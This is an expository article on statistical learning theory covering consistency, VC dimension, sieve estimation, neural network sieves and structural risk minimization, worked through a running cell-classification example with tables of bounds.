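# Consistency guarantees for optimizers whose hypothesis class expands over time

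## Growing hypothesis classes and what counts as convergence

In statistics and machine learning, a consistency guarantee is a theorem that a learner's performance approaches the best achievable as its data accumulate. The textbook theorems mostly concern a learner that chooses from a fixed set of candidate predictors, called its hypothesis class. But a learner can also start with a small class and enlarge it as evidence comes in, just as a statistician might try straight lines first and then curves if the lines fit badly. Enlarging the class removes a limit on what the learner can achieve, but it also gives the learner more ways to mistake noise for pattern and, if the learner acts in the world, more ways to exploit flaws in its objective. Whether such a learner still converges to good behaviour depends on how fast the class grows, who decides that it should grow, and what "converges" means,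 since the theorems differ a good deal in strength.

### Risk and the cell example

The standard setting is classification. A learner receives n examples, each consisting of an input x and a label, and returns a rule (a hypothesis) for labelling new inputs. The risk of a hypothesis is its expected loss on new data. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, risk is the probability of error. The learner cannot compute the risk because the distribution that generates the data is unknown, but it can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the sample. The obvious way to learn is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the hypothesis in the class with the lowest empirical risk.

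The theory makes the strong assumption that all examples, old and new, come independently from one fixed distribution. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives drug discovery as a case that violates this assumption. Chemists choose by hand which compounds to test, so the labelled compounds do not represent the rest.

In our running example, the input x is uniformly distributed on [0,1]. The correct label is 1 when x is below 1/3 and 0 otherwise, but each recorded label is wrong with probability 0.1. Someone who knew all this would still mispredict a tenth of the labels, so the lowest possible risk, the Bayes risk, is 0.1. Without being given the threshold 1/3, the learner divides the interval into k equal cells and assigns each cell a single label, which makes 2^k possible rules. Nowak and Sritanyaratana (2010) analyse rules of this type in *Lecture 24* and observe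 that ERM amounts to a majority vote within each cell. The class grows by doubling k, which splits every cell in two and keeps all the old rules available.

### What more data cannot repair

Doubling the number of cells never puts a boundary at 1/3, so one cell always straddles it. The best k-cell rule labels that cell according to its larger part and mislabels the smaller part, which is a third of the cell and has length 1/(3k). There the rule is wrong 90% of the time instead of 10%, so its risk exceeds the Bayes risk by 0.8/(3k). With four cells the excess is 0.067, even with a billion examples.

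This is the approximation error: how far the best member of the class falls short of the best possible rule. The learner also has an estimation error, because with finite data it may not find the best member. The two add up to the excess risk:

R(chosen rule) − R(Bayes rule) = (R(chosen rule) − R(best in class)) + (R(best in class) − R(Bayes rule))

The first bracket is the estimation error and the second the approximation error. (Conventions vary. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, count the Bayes risk itself as part of the approximation error.)

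Letting the learner choose among all functions from [0,1] to the two labels eliminates the approximation error of a small class, but ERM can then select a poor rule. Consider a rule that repeats the recorded label at every input in the sample and outputs 0 everywhere else. Its empirical risk is zero, lower than the Bayes rule's, yet it outputs 0 on almost every new input and errs about 37% of the time. If it output 1 by default instead, it would err about 63% of the time. Both versions have zero empirical risk, so ERM could return either.

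Choosing more sensibly among the perfect fits helps only partly. The nearest-neighbour rule also fits the sample perfectly, because it copies the label of the closest example. Away from the boundary, the copied label and the new label are each wrong with probability 0.1, so they disagree with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf use this calculation to show that the rule's error stays near 0.18 at any sample size, although an error of 0.1 is possible.

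The same problem affects every learning algorithm, not only ERM, by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's version of the no-free-lunch theorem. If 2n points are labelled by coin flips, a learner with a sample of size n sees at most half of them. Its guesses on the rest are right half the time, so its error averaged over all labellings is at least one quarter. Its error must therefore be at least one quarter on some labelling, even though a perfect rule for that labelling exists.

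### Capacity and uniform convergence

Many classes lie between four cells and all functions, and the theory describes how large a class one can safely use. For a single rule chosen before the data arrive, the law of large numbers is enough to ensure that empirical risk converges to true risk. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the two differ by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). ERM, however, chooses a rule after seeing the data, and it favours rules that did well on the sample by chance. So one needs uniform convergence, meaning that empirical risk approaches true risk for all members of the class at once.

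For a finite class, Nowak and Sritanyaratana get there by adding up the failure probabilities of all the rules. If every empirical risk lies within ε of the truth, ERM's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best rule: ε because the chosen rule may look better than it is, and ε because the best rule may look worse. With 2^k rules, and a probability δ of failure, this gives

estimation error ≤ 2·√((k·ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

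With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the cell example looks like this:

| Cells (k) | Approximation error | Bound on estimation error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.267 | 0.030 | 0.296 |
| 4 | 0.067 | 0.036 | 0.103 |
| 16 | 0.017 | 0.054 | 0.071 |
| 64 | 0.004 | 0.098 | 0.102 |
| 256 | 0.001 | 0.190 | 0.191 |
| 1,024 | 0.0003 | 0.378 | 0.378 |

Adding cells improves the guarantee up to a point, then weakens it. The bound holds for every distribution, but it is loose for this one. With 16 cells, each cell receives about 625 examples, and their majority label will almost never be the wrong one for that cell.

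Counting the rules in a class doesn't work when the class is infinite, so the theory uses a measure of capacity, meaning how many different patterns the class can fit. The main measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For the cell rules it is k, because k points can be labelled in every way if each has its own cell, but with k + 1 points at least two share a cell and must get the same label. The VC dimension doesn't always match the number of parameters. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) cites rules based on sin(αx), which have one adjustable number, α, but infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough oscillation can reproduce any labelling of suitably placed points.

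VC dimension is the right measure because a class of binary rules has uniform convergence, at a rate that holds for every distribution, exactly when its VC dimension is finite. With probability at least 1 − δ over a sample of size n, the gap between empirical and true risk is then at most a constant times √((VC dimension + ln(1/δ))/n). For a lower bound, Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, proves that when the sample is no larger than half the VC dimension, for any learner there is some distribution on which its error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though a member of the class makes no errors on that distribution.

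### Who decides when the class grows

These bounds require that the class not depend on the sample, a condition that a growing class can easily break. Suppose a learner looks at its data and adds to its class a single rule that reproduces every label. The VC dimension rises by at most one, but the bound does not apply to the new rule because the learner used the data to choose it. *Nonuniform Learning* (Sutherland, 2024) compares the condition to a norm on the programming-puzzle site Code Golf, where contestants compete to write the shortest program and by default may not use a language written after the contest started.

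The available proofs therefore depend on what controls the growth. The simplest option is a growth schedule, fixed before seeing any data, that sets how much capacity to allow at each sample size. In the example, k doubles at preset sample sizes. The class at each size can then be treated as fixed, so the ordinary bound applies. The central question for sieve estimation is how fast the schedule can let capacity grow.

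Alternatively, the learner can use the data to choose the number of cells. It considers 1, 2, 4, 8 and more cells together and picks the combination of cell count and rule that minimizes empirical risk plus a penalty for capacity. This is structural risk minimization, which Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* presents alongside ERM as a second principle for cases where the sample is small relative to the VC dimension. The bound must now hold for every cell count simultaneously, which can be achieved by dividing the allowed failure probability δ among the classes, for example δ/2 for the first, δ/4 for the next, and so on. The sequence of classes must still be fixed before the sample is drawn.

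New hypotheses may also come from outside. A colleague might suggest a rule with a single cut at an arbitrary point, which no finite number of doublings would have produced. Nobody listed that rule beforehand, and the colleague may have thought of it while looking at the same data, so its good fit to those data is weak evidence for it.

Finally, an agent may enlarge its own class by rewriting the part of itself that generates candidates. The decision to grow is then an output of the learning process, so a guarantee has to cover every class that the agent's rule for accepting changes could lead it to use, including those it never reaches.

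### A ladder of guarantees

Three kinds of guarantee recur in this literature. In each, once the sample is large enough, the learner's risk exceeds that of a comparison hypothesis h by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantees differ in what the required sample size may depend on.

| Guarantee | The required sample size may depend on | A class that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| PAC learnability | ε and δ | rules with 64 cells |
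| Nonuniform learnability | ε, δ and the hypothesis h | rules with 1, 2, 4, 8, … cells, without limit |
| Universal consistency | ε, δ, h and the data distribution | all rules on [0,1] |

A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee lets a designer calculate the required sample size before collecting any data. For example, with 10,000 examples, ERM's error is within 0.1 of the best 64-cell rule's with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution. Such a guarantee is possible exactly when the hypothesis class has finite VC dimension.

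Without a limit on the number of cells, the VC dimension is infinite, so no single sample size is enough. Yet the sample size needed to compete with a given 64-cell rule can still be independent of the distribution. This property is called nonuniform learnability, a notion that Sterkenburg traces to Benedek and Itai in 1988, and it holds exactly for countable unions of classes with finite VC dimension. In practice, nobody knows beforehand which rule is best or, therefore, how much data will be enough. The learner can still bound the risk of the rule it ends up with.

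Universal consistency sets a harder target but guarantees much less about how quickly the learner reaches it. The risk must tend to the Bayes risk for every distribution, but the rate may depend on the distribution, which the learner does not know. In 1977 Stone gave the first proof that a classifier has this property, for a nearest-neighbour rule that takes a vote among a slowly growing number of neighbours. This does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, by which any learner does badly on some distribution at a given sample size. Consistency only requires that, once the distribution is fixed, the learner does well when the sample is large enough.

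Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David think the weakest guarantee is not worth very much. They describe an algorithm, Memorize, that stores its examples, takes a majority vote among stored copies of an input, and gives a default answer for any input it has not seen. If the possible inputs are countable, Memorize is universally consistent because every input that matters eventually turns up, but it never generalizes. They add that one can make almost any learner consistent in this setting by having it fall back on Memorize whenever its own error bound looks poor. In contrast, *Differentially-Private Bayes Consistency* (2022) argues that PAC learning is too pessimistic because it lets the worst distribution change with the sample size, whereas the distribution in a real problem usually stays fixed as the data come in.

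Of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's objections to consistency, the most serious for a learner with a growing class is that consistency doesn't help diagnose poor performance. When a PAC learner does badly, its bound limits how much of the loss can be estimation error. If the loss exceeds that limit, the class is too poor and a richer one is worth trying. When a learner that is merely consistent does badly, its guarantee gives no way to tell whether it needs a richer class or just more data, and enlarging the class is harmful if it just needs more data.

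### Learners that act

An agent's actions influence what it sees next and sometimes which options it has left, so the examples it receives are not independent. The candidates are now policies, ways of choosing actions based on past observations, and together they form a policy class.

One measure of success is long-run average reward, the limit of total reward divided by the number of steps. An agent that blunders for a million steps and then acts perfectly has the same long-run average as one that was perfect from the start, provided it did nothing irreversible. Regret, the total reward the agent loses relative to a chosen comparison policy, includes the loss from those early blunders. If regret after T steps grows like √T, the loss per step shrinks like 1/√T and the agent's average reward catches up with the comparison policy's, but if regret keeps growing in proportion to T, the gap between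 the averages never closes.

A regret bound limits an agent's losses only relative to the comparison policy. Suppose the agent in the cell example bets on each label and wins 1 for a correct guess. The best four-cell rule wins 83.3% of its bets and the Bayes rule wins 90%. An agent whose regret per step against the best four-cell rule falls to zero may therefore keep losing 0.067 per step against the Bayes rule forever. Regret against the best policy in the class corresponds to estimation error and omits approximation error. When the class grows, the comparison policy has to change with it.

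Risk, average reward and regret are all defined in terms of the loss or reward the learner optimizes, even if its designers intended something else. If the person labelling the examples labels every x above 0.8 as 1, a universally consistent learner will converge to a rule that outputs 1 there too.

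## Sieve estimation: enlarging the class on a schedule set in advance

Statisticians call enlarging a class on a preset schedule the method of sieves. A sieve is a sequence of growing classes, one for each sample size n, that together approximate a much larger class. Most accounts credit the idea to Ulf Grenander, who set it out in a 1981 book. Stuart Geman and Chii-Ruey Hwang applied it to maximum likelihood a year later.

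### Maximum likelihood with too many candidates

Maximum likelihood estimates a probability density by choosing the candidate under which the observed data would have been most probable. This is ERM with the loss −log f(x), where f is the candidate density and x an observation. It works well for a family with a few adjustable numbers, such as bell curves with a centre and a width. If every density on the line is a candidate, no density maximizes the likelihood. Averaging n bell curves of width h, one centred on each observation, gives a density of at least about 0.4/(nh) at every observation, so the likelihood rises without limit as h shrinks. As this happens, the density narrows to n spikes. It memorizes the sample, like the rule that repeats recorded labels, and gives almost no probability to values that have not yet occurred.

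Maximum likelihood can fail even when the class is restricted in a way that looks sensible. Royset and Wets (2018), in *Variational Analysis of Constrained M-Estimators*, point out that it fails for densities with a single peak, because the peak can become a spike at one observation. Maximum likelihood also fails for a mixture of only two bell curves, because one curve can cover all the data while the other shrinks onto a single point.

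Grenander's remedy was to maximize the likelihood over a restricted class and relax the restriction as the sample size n grows. For example, one might allow at most m bell curves, none narrower than h, and let m rise and h fall as n increases. The likelihood is then bounded at each n, and the restrictions disappear in the limit.

An early use of sieves was in positron emission tomography, a form of medical imaging in which a scanner counts particles emitted by a tracer in the body and software reconstructs an image from the counts. Larry Shepp and Yehuda Vardi had proposed reconstructing the image by maximum likelihood, but artefacts appeared as their algorithm approached the maximum, because the image had too many free values for the number of counts. In 1985 Donald Snyder and Michael Miller used a sieve that matched the resolution to the number of counts, so a longer scan allowed a finer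 image.

*Regularized-Likelihood Deconvolution with Posterior-Density Reconstruction* (2026) uses a sieve of this kind, a growing mixture of bell curves, to estimate the density of a quantity that can only be measured with error. The classes contain densities for the hidden quantity, but the likelihood concerns the noisy measurements. The proof must therefore show both that the estimate fits the measurements well and that two hidden densities cannot differ much if they predict nearly the same measurements. The second requirement also limits how fast the sieve can grow.

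### Why a sieve converges

The basic theorem for classification has two conditions, one for each part of the excess risk. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, consider a sequence of classes with finite VC dimensions whose best risk approaches the Bayes risk for every distribution. Let V_n be the VC dimension of the class that the schedule assigns to sample size n. If the schedule eventually moves past every class in the sequence, and

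V_n · log n / n → 0,

then ERM over the scheduled class is universally consistent. The convergence is also strong, meaning that the risk of the chosen rule tends to the Bayes risk with probability one.

The approximation error vanishes because the classes become dense, which here means that they eventually contain a rule as close as desired to the best possible one. The cell rules meet this condition because small enough cells can approximate any set of inputs on which 1 is the better label. Growth alone does not ensure density. If the learner kept splitting cells in the left half of [0,1] but left the right half as a single cell, its class would grow forever, but no rule in it could closely approximate a boundary at 3/4.

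The estimation error takes more work. Because the schedule ignores the data, the uniform convergence bound applies to the scheduled class at each n. For a class of VC dimension V greater than 2, it can take the form

P(estimation error > ε) ≤ 8 · n^V · exp(−nε²/128).

The factor n^V limits how many different labellings of n points the class can produce. The exponential limits the chance that any one of them is misleading. With V_n in place of V, the right-hand side becomes

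8 · exp(−n · (ε²/128 − V_n · ln n / n)).

Since V_n · ln n / n tends to zero, it eventually drops below ε²/256, and from then on the probability is at most 8 · exp(−nε²/256). These probabilities have a finite sum over n, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the estimation error almost surely exceeds ε only finitely many times. This holds for every ε, so the estimation error tends to zero with probability one.

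The growth condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the constants in the proof are far too conservative for practical use. For a class of VC dimension 10, the bound requires about 1.9 million examples to guarantee an estimation error below 0.1 with 95% confidence. For rules with 10 cells, counting the 2^10 rules gives the same guarantee with about 2,100 examples. Counting also removes the logarithm from the growth condition, so the number of cells k only has to satisfy k/n → 0. Devroye and colleagues show that this weaker condition is also enough for polynomial classifiers, where k is the number of terms in the polynomial.

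Another assumption is that the learner finds the rule with the lowest empirical risk. For cells, this takes only a majority vote in each one. The same authors warn that for many richer classes the search can take time exponential in n, far longer than simple consistent methods such as nearest-neighbour voting.

Uniform convergence is also a stronger condition than ERM needs. ERM chooses badly only if a bad hypothesis has a low empirical risk or all the good ones have high empirical risks. It is therefore enough that no hypothesis has an empirical risk far below its true risk, and that one good hypothesis in each class has an empirical risk close to its true risk. Overestimating the risk of a bad hypothesis does no harm. Royset and Wets trace this one-sided condition to the statistician Abraham Wald and extend it to sieves. The condition suits maximum likelihood, where the loss has no upper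 limit because a candidate density can be almost zero at a possible observation. Royset and Wets's approach avoids capacity calculations, but they leave the speed of convergence for later work.

### Choosing the growth rate

The consistency theorem allows the number of cells to grow like log n, √n or n/(log n)². Choosing among these schedules requires knowing how fast the approximation error falls, which depends on the function to be learned.

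The calculation is easiest for regression, where the learner predicts a number instead of a label. Suppose each outcome is f(x) plus independent noise with variance σ², x is uniform on [0,1], and f is Lipschitz, meaning that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·|x − x′| for some constant L and all x and x′. The learner divides the interval into k equal cells and predicts the average outcome in each cell, which is ERM with squared loss.

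Within a cell of width 1/k, f varies by at most L/k, so replacing it by a constant costs a squared error of at most L²/k². This is the squared bias, the regression counterpart of approximation error. Each cell contains about n/k observations, and the average of that many noisy outcomes has a variance of about σ²k/n. The total is then roughly

L²/k² + σ²k/n.

Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives k = (2L²n/σ²)^(1/3). The best number of cells therefore grows like n^(1/3), and the squared error falls like n^(−2/3). With all constants set to 1, the best number of cells is 10 at n = 1,000 and 100 at n = 1,000,000. The table compares other schedules by the sum 1/k² + k/n.

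| Schedule for k | k at n = 1,000 | Squared error | k at n = 1,000,000 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 throughout | 10 | 0.020 | 10 | 0.0100 |
| ln n | 7 | 0.027 | 14 | 0.0051 |
| n^(1/3) | 10 | 0.020 | 100 | 0.0002 |
| √n | 32 | 0.033 | 1,000 | 0.0010 |
| n | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1,000,000 | 1.0 |

The three middle schedules all converge, but at a million observations the error under ln n is about 25 times the error under n^(1/3). If growth stops at 10 cells, a thousand times more data only halves the error, and the bound never falls below 0.01. If k grows in proportion to n, each cell always has too few observations to average out the noise, so the error does not fall.

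The same calculation works for smoother functions and more inputs. Let d be the number of inputs and p the smoothness of f, roughly the number of derivatives that stay bounded (a Lipschitz function has p = 1). Dividing the input space into k cells gives each cell a side of length k^(−1/d). If the learner fits a polynomial of suitable degree in each cell instead of a constant, the squared bias is of order k^(−2p/d), while the variance is still of order k/n. The two are equal when

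k ≈ n^(d/(2p+d)), which gives a squared error of order n^(−2p/(2p+d)).

With p = d = 1, this gives the exponents 1/3 and −2/3. With ten inputs and p = 1, a million observations require about 100,000 cells, and the squared error is about 0.2, a thousand times the error with one input. Halving that error takes 64 times as much data. Greater smoothness can compensate for the extra inputs, because ten inputs with p = 10 give the same exponents as one input with p = 1.

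A learner that assumes a known smoothness also gets a stronger guarantee than universal consistency. For a given L and noise variance, the calculation above gives one rate that holds for all L-Lipschitz functions at once.

### One observation per cell

In classification, a hypothesis class that grows too fast can make the learner reproduce label noise. Suppose that 20% of recorded labels are wrong at random, so that the Bayes risk is 0.2, and that the schedule creates so many cells that each contains exactly one observation. The majority vote in each cell then copies the one observed label. Away from any true boundary, the learner errs with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, as the nearest-neighbour rule does, compared with the Bayes risk of 0.2. More data does not help if every new observation adds a new cell.

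A few more observations per cell reduce the excess error but do not eliminate it. With three per cell, the majority is wrong in 10.4% of cells, and the error is 26.2%. With nine per cell the error is 21.2%, and with 25 it is almost exactly 20%. The error depends on n/k, the number of observations per cell, and not on n itself. If a schedule keeps three observations in each cell, the error will still be 26.2% after a billion examples. For convergence, n/k must grow without limit, however slowly, which is again the condition k/n → 0.

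Copying the recorded labels increases error here because some of them are wrong. If every label were correct, a single observation would be enough to label a cell that no boundary crosses. The best growth rate therefore depends on the noise as well as on smoothness. In the earlier problem with a boundary at 1/3, the approximation error is of order 1/k. With noisy labels, the general VC bound on the estimation error is of order √(k·log n/n), and the two balance when k is of order (n/log n)^(1/3), or about 42 cells at n = 1,000,000. Without noise, a sharper bound of Vapnik's, reported by Devroye and colleagues, is of order k·log n/n. The two then balance when k is of order (n/log n)^(1/2), or about 269 cells for the same n.

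### Neural networks as sieves

A neural network with one hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the outputs of r simple functions, called hidden units. In the standard version, each hidden unit applies an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to a weighted sum of the inputs. With enough units, such a network can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as desired, so networks of increasing size form a natural sieve.

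A network's capacity depends on more than its number of units. Krzyzak, Linder and Lugosi (1996), in *Nonparametric Estimation and Classification Using Radial Basis Function Nets*, study networks whose units respond to the distance between the input and a centre. They show that for some smooth, single-peaked response curves, no distribution-free error bound exists. At any sample size, and for any method of setting the network's parameters from the data, there is a distribution for which the error exceeds the Bayes risk by more than a fixed constant. Theorems on network sieves for regression therefore usually also limit the size of the output weights, and let that limit grow with r.

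Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Asymptotic Properties of Neural Network Sieve Estimators*, treat sigmoid networks with a fixed number of inputs. They let V be the largest allowed sum of the absolute output weights and prove consistency if

r · V² · log(rV) / n → 0.

If each output weight stays bounded, V can grow like r, and the condition becomes r³·log r / n → 0, so the number of units must grow more slowly than (n/log n)^(1/3). If V stays constant and the noise has thin tails, the much weaker condition r·log r / n → 0 is enough for uniform convergence, but the networks can approximate only a smoother subset of the continuous functions. A constant V therefore leaves a bias when the target lies outside that subset, as a fixed number of cells does for targets it cannot represent.

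This theorem assumes a continuous target, independent noise with finite variance, and fixed rather than random inputs. It measures error only at the inputs in the sample, so it does not by itself bound the risk on new inputs. Its guarantee covers the fitted function but not the weights. One unit's output weight can be split between two otherwise identical units in infinitely many ways, so different weights can give the same function. In the paper's simulation, even a network with two hidden units did not seem to recover its true weights.

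With random inputs, the available conditions are stricter. Krzyzak and colleagues allow any distribution for which the outcome has a finite mean square, and they limit the sum of squared output weights to B. Their radial-basis sieve is consistent if r³·B²·log(rB)/n → 0. Gábor Lugosi and Kenneth Zeger had proved a similar theorem for sigmoid networks in 1995, with the condition r·V⁴·log(rV)/n → 0. They also showed that if uniform convergence holds for bounded outcomes, the estimation error vanishes for every outcome with a finite mean square.

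| Theorem | Inputs | Target | Sufficient condition | Limit on r if each output weight stays bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | fixed | continuous | r·V²·log(rV)/n → 0 | below order (n/log n)^(1/3) |
| Lugosi and Zeger | random | any, if the outcome has a finite mean square | r·V⁴·log(rV)/n → 0 | below order (n/log n)^(1/5) |
| Krzyzak and colleagues | random | any, if the outcome has a finite mean square | r³·B²·log(rB)/n → 0 | below order (n/log n)^(1/5) |

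The difference between V² and V⁴ arises because the probability bounds involve the square of the range of the random terms that depend on the network. When the inputs are fixed, the only such term is the noise multiplied by the network's output, which is at most V. When the inputs are random, the squared output also varies from sample to sample, and it can be as large as V². The gap between the exponents 1/3 and 1/5 therefore reflects the assumptions and the method of proof. All three conditions are sufficient only, so a network that violates one of them, such as a network with n^(1/4) units on random inputs, may still behave well.

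Consistency doesn't establish how fast the error shrinks, so Shen and colleagues also derive a rate for a narrower set of targets, functions whose Fourier transform puts limited weight on high frequencies. For these, the squared approximation error falls like r^(−1−1/d), while the squared estimation error grows like r·log n/n. Equating the two gives r of order (n/log n)^(d/(2d+1)). (The paper prints the exponent as d/(2+d), which satisfies its own inequality only for d = 1, but its final rate is correct.) The squared error then falls like (n/log n)^(−(d+1)/(2d+1)), which matches the rate Xiaohong Chen and Xiaotong Shen obtained in 1998.

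This rate hardly worsens as inputs are added, since its exponent never rises above −1/2. With ten inputs, a million observations and all constants set to 1, the squared error is about 0.006 for networks, compared with 0.2 for cells and a Lipschitz function. This comparison overstates the advantage of networks because the two results cover different functions. The limit on high frequencies excludes more functions as the number of inputs grows, and a Lipschitz function of ten inputs need not satisfy it.

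To get confidence intervals as well as convergence, the network has to grow more slowly still. Shen and colleagues prove that the average difference between the fitted and true functions, suitably scaled, approaches a normal distribution. In their example of a sufficient schedule for bounded output weights, r grows more slowly than n^(1/8)/(log n)². Even without the logarithmic factor, n^(1/8) is only 5.6 at a million observations, compared with 100 for n^(1/3).

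### The smoothness the learner does not know

The best schedule depends on p, which the learner rarely knows. Overestimating p increases the error more than underestimating it. Suppose there is one input and a million observations, the learner fits a straight line in each cell, and all constants are 1. If p = 2, about 16 cells are best and the squared error is about 0.00003. A learner who assumes p = 1 uses 100 cells and gets 0.0001, about three times as much. If p = 1, the best squared error is 0.0002, but a learner who assumes p = 2 uses 16 cells and gets 0.0039, about twenty times as much. Both learners are consistent, so consistency alone gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

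More data does not correct a bad guess either, because the schedule depends only on the sample size. If a learner wrongly assumes p = 2, its error still tends to zero, but more slowly than under the best schedule. Devroye and colleagues conclude that no schedule fixed in advance can balance the two errors for all distributions, so they use the data to choose the class.

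## Structural risk minimization: letting the data choose the class

In 1974 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published structural risk minimization (SRM), a method for choosing the class from the data. A growth schedule allows one class at each sample size, whereas an SRM learner considers all the classes H₁, H₂, H₃, … together and picks the hypothesis that minimizes empirical risk plus a penalty for the capacity of its class. It picks a hypothesis from a richer class over one from a simpler class only if the empirical risk is lower by more than the difference in penalties.

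### Splitting the failure probability

The penalty comes from uniform convergence. For a single class H_j fixed before the data arrive, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the class has empirical risk within ε_j(n, δ) of its true risk. A learner that compares many classes needs these bounds to hold simultaneously. If each bound could fail with probability δ, the union bound would add these probabilities, and for an infinite list of classes the sum would be infinite and guarantee nothing.

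Vapnik and Chervonenkis's approach is to divide δ among the classes. The designer chooses weights w(1), w(2), w(3), … that sum to at most 1, and allows the bound for class j to fail with probability w(j)·δ. The probability that any of them fails is then at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, for every class j and every hypothesis h in it,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + ε_j(n, w(j)·δ),

where R is the risk and R̂ the empirical risk. SRM minimizes the right-hand side. The weights cannot all be equal if the list is infinite, but w(j) = 6/(π²j²) works, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6.

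A comparison with the other hypotheses follows in two steps. The chosen rule has the lowest score, so its risk is at most the score of any other hypothesis h. Uniform convergence also limits how far h's empirical risk can lie above its true risk. Therefore

R(chosen rule) ≤ R(h) + 2·ε_j(n, w(j)·δ) for every class j and every h in H_j.

Sterkenburg calls the first inequality a "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" bound because the learner can compute its right-hand side. The second, an oracle bound, compares the learner with the best hypothesis on the list, but computing the bound requires knowing which hypothesis is best.

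### More cells as the sample grows

In the cell example, let class j contain the rules with k = 2^(j−1) cells, so that the list runs 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Counting the 2^k rules in each class gives the penalty

√((k·ln 2 + ln(2/δ) + ln(π²j²/6)) / (2n)).

The table shows the scores for δ = 0.05. It uses the risk of the best rule in each class, 0.1 + 0.8/(3k), instead of the lowest empirical risk, because the two are close when each cell holds many examples.

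| Examples (n) | 8 cells | 16 cells | 32 cells | 64 cells | 128 cells | SRM's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.278 | 0.292 | 0.332 | 0.400 | 0.504 | 8 |
| 3,000 | 0.179 | 0.172 | 0.179 | 0.198 | 0.229 | 16 |
| 30,000 | 0.148 | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.134 | 0.142 | 32 |
| 300,000 | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.115 | 0.114 | 0.115 | 64 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.135 | 0.118 | 0.111 | 0.107 | 0.106 | 128 |

The chosen number of cells doubles with each tenfold increase in data, which is roughly the n^(1/3) growth that balances the two errors in this problem. With 300 examples, chance could easily change the choice to 4 or 16 cells, but the choice is more stable in the larger samples.

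SRM requires no prior knowledge of how fast the approximation error falls. If the boundary were at 1/4 instead of 1/3, four cells would fit it exactly, and SRM would choose four cells at every sample size in the table. A schedule that guarantees consistency for all distributions would keep adding unnecessary cells.

The learner needs to check only finitely many classes, even though the list is infinite. Under Sutherland's stopping rule, it can stop once the penalties of all remaining classes exceed the best score so far, because empirical risk cannot be negative. With 300 examples, the best score is 0.278 and the penalty for 64 cells is already 0.296, so the learner can stop after 32 cells.

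The list can also consist of classes of neural networks, which Vapnik suggests ordering by the number of hidden units, by a limit on the size of the weights, or by how much the inputs are smoothed beforehand. Limiting the weights leads to weight decay, a standard training method that adds a multiple of the squared weights to the empirical risk. He reports results on handwritten and printed digits from the US Postal Service, with 9,709 training and 2,007 test examples. A five-layer network trained by ERM misread 5.1% of the test digits. A form of weight decay reduced this to 4.1%, and smoothing reduced it to 3.95%. These results support limiting capacity, but they do not show that the SRM bound sets the right limit.

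### Which sets of classifiers are nonuniformly learnable

A set of binary classifiers is nonuniformly learnable exactly when it is a countable union of agnostically PAC-learnable classes, meaning classes for which the PAC guarantee holds even if every member makes errors. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) credits Benedek and Itai with proving a version of this in 1994 for distributions on which some classifier in the set makes no errors.

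One direction of the proof uses SRM. A PAC-learnable class of binary classifiers has finite VC dimension and therefore uniform convergence. For any h in class j, if the sample size n is large enough that ε_j(n, w(j)·δ) ≤ ε/2, the oracle bound guarantees that the learner's risk is at most ε above h's risk. The required n depends on ε, δ and j, but not on the distribution.

For the converse, suppose some algorithm learns the set H nonuniformly. Let H_m contain every hypothesis for which m examples are enough to bring the algorithm's error within 1/8 of the hypothesis's error with probability at least 7/8. Each hypothesis in H needs only a finite sample, so it belongs to some H_m, and H is the union of these classes. If some H_m had infinite VC dimension, the no-free-lunch bound would give a distribution that a member of H_m fits perfectly but on which the algorithm's error after m examples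 exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. That contradicts the definition of H_m, so every H_m has finite VC dimension and is PAC-learnable.

The union can have infinite VC dimension, as the cell rules do when the number of cells is unlimited. Another example, from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, is the set of classifiers on the line that output 1 where a polynomial is positive. The classifiers given by polynomials of degree d have VC dimension d + 1, so the union over all degrees has infinite VC dimension.

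The penalty is essential for a union of this kind. Sterkenburg proves that ERM cannot nonuniformly learn any set of infinite VC dimension, even when ERM is consistent.

When there are infinitely many possible inputs, a countable union of classes with finite VC dimension cannot contain every function. Given any list of such classes H₁, H₂, …, we can choose disjoint sets of inputs K₁, K₂, …, with each Kₙ larger than the VC dimension of Hₙ. Each Kₙ then has a labelling that no rule in Hₙ produces. A function that combines these labellings belongs to none of the classes. Therefore, no learner can compete with every function at a sample size that is independent of the distribution.

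A similar theorem holds for online learning, where the learner predicts one label at a time and finds out after each prediction whether it was right. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (2023) shows that if some hypothesis is always right, nonuniform learning is possible exactly for countable unions of classes with finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes the best learner can be forced to make. The cell classes qualify because the learner can predict by majority vote among the rules that have made no mistakes. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of those rules, so a class of 2^k rules allows at most k mistakes.

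### The price of not knowing the right class

Someone who knew that 64 cells was the right number could use ERM on that class alone and give it the whole failure probability δ. SRM gives this class, the seventh in the list, only w(7)·δ. This adds ln(π²·49/6), or about 4.4, to a numerator of about 48, so SRM needs about 9% more examples for the same bound on the gap. For 1,024 cells, it needs less than 1% more.

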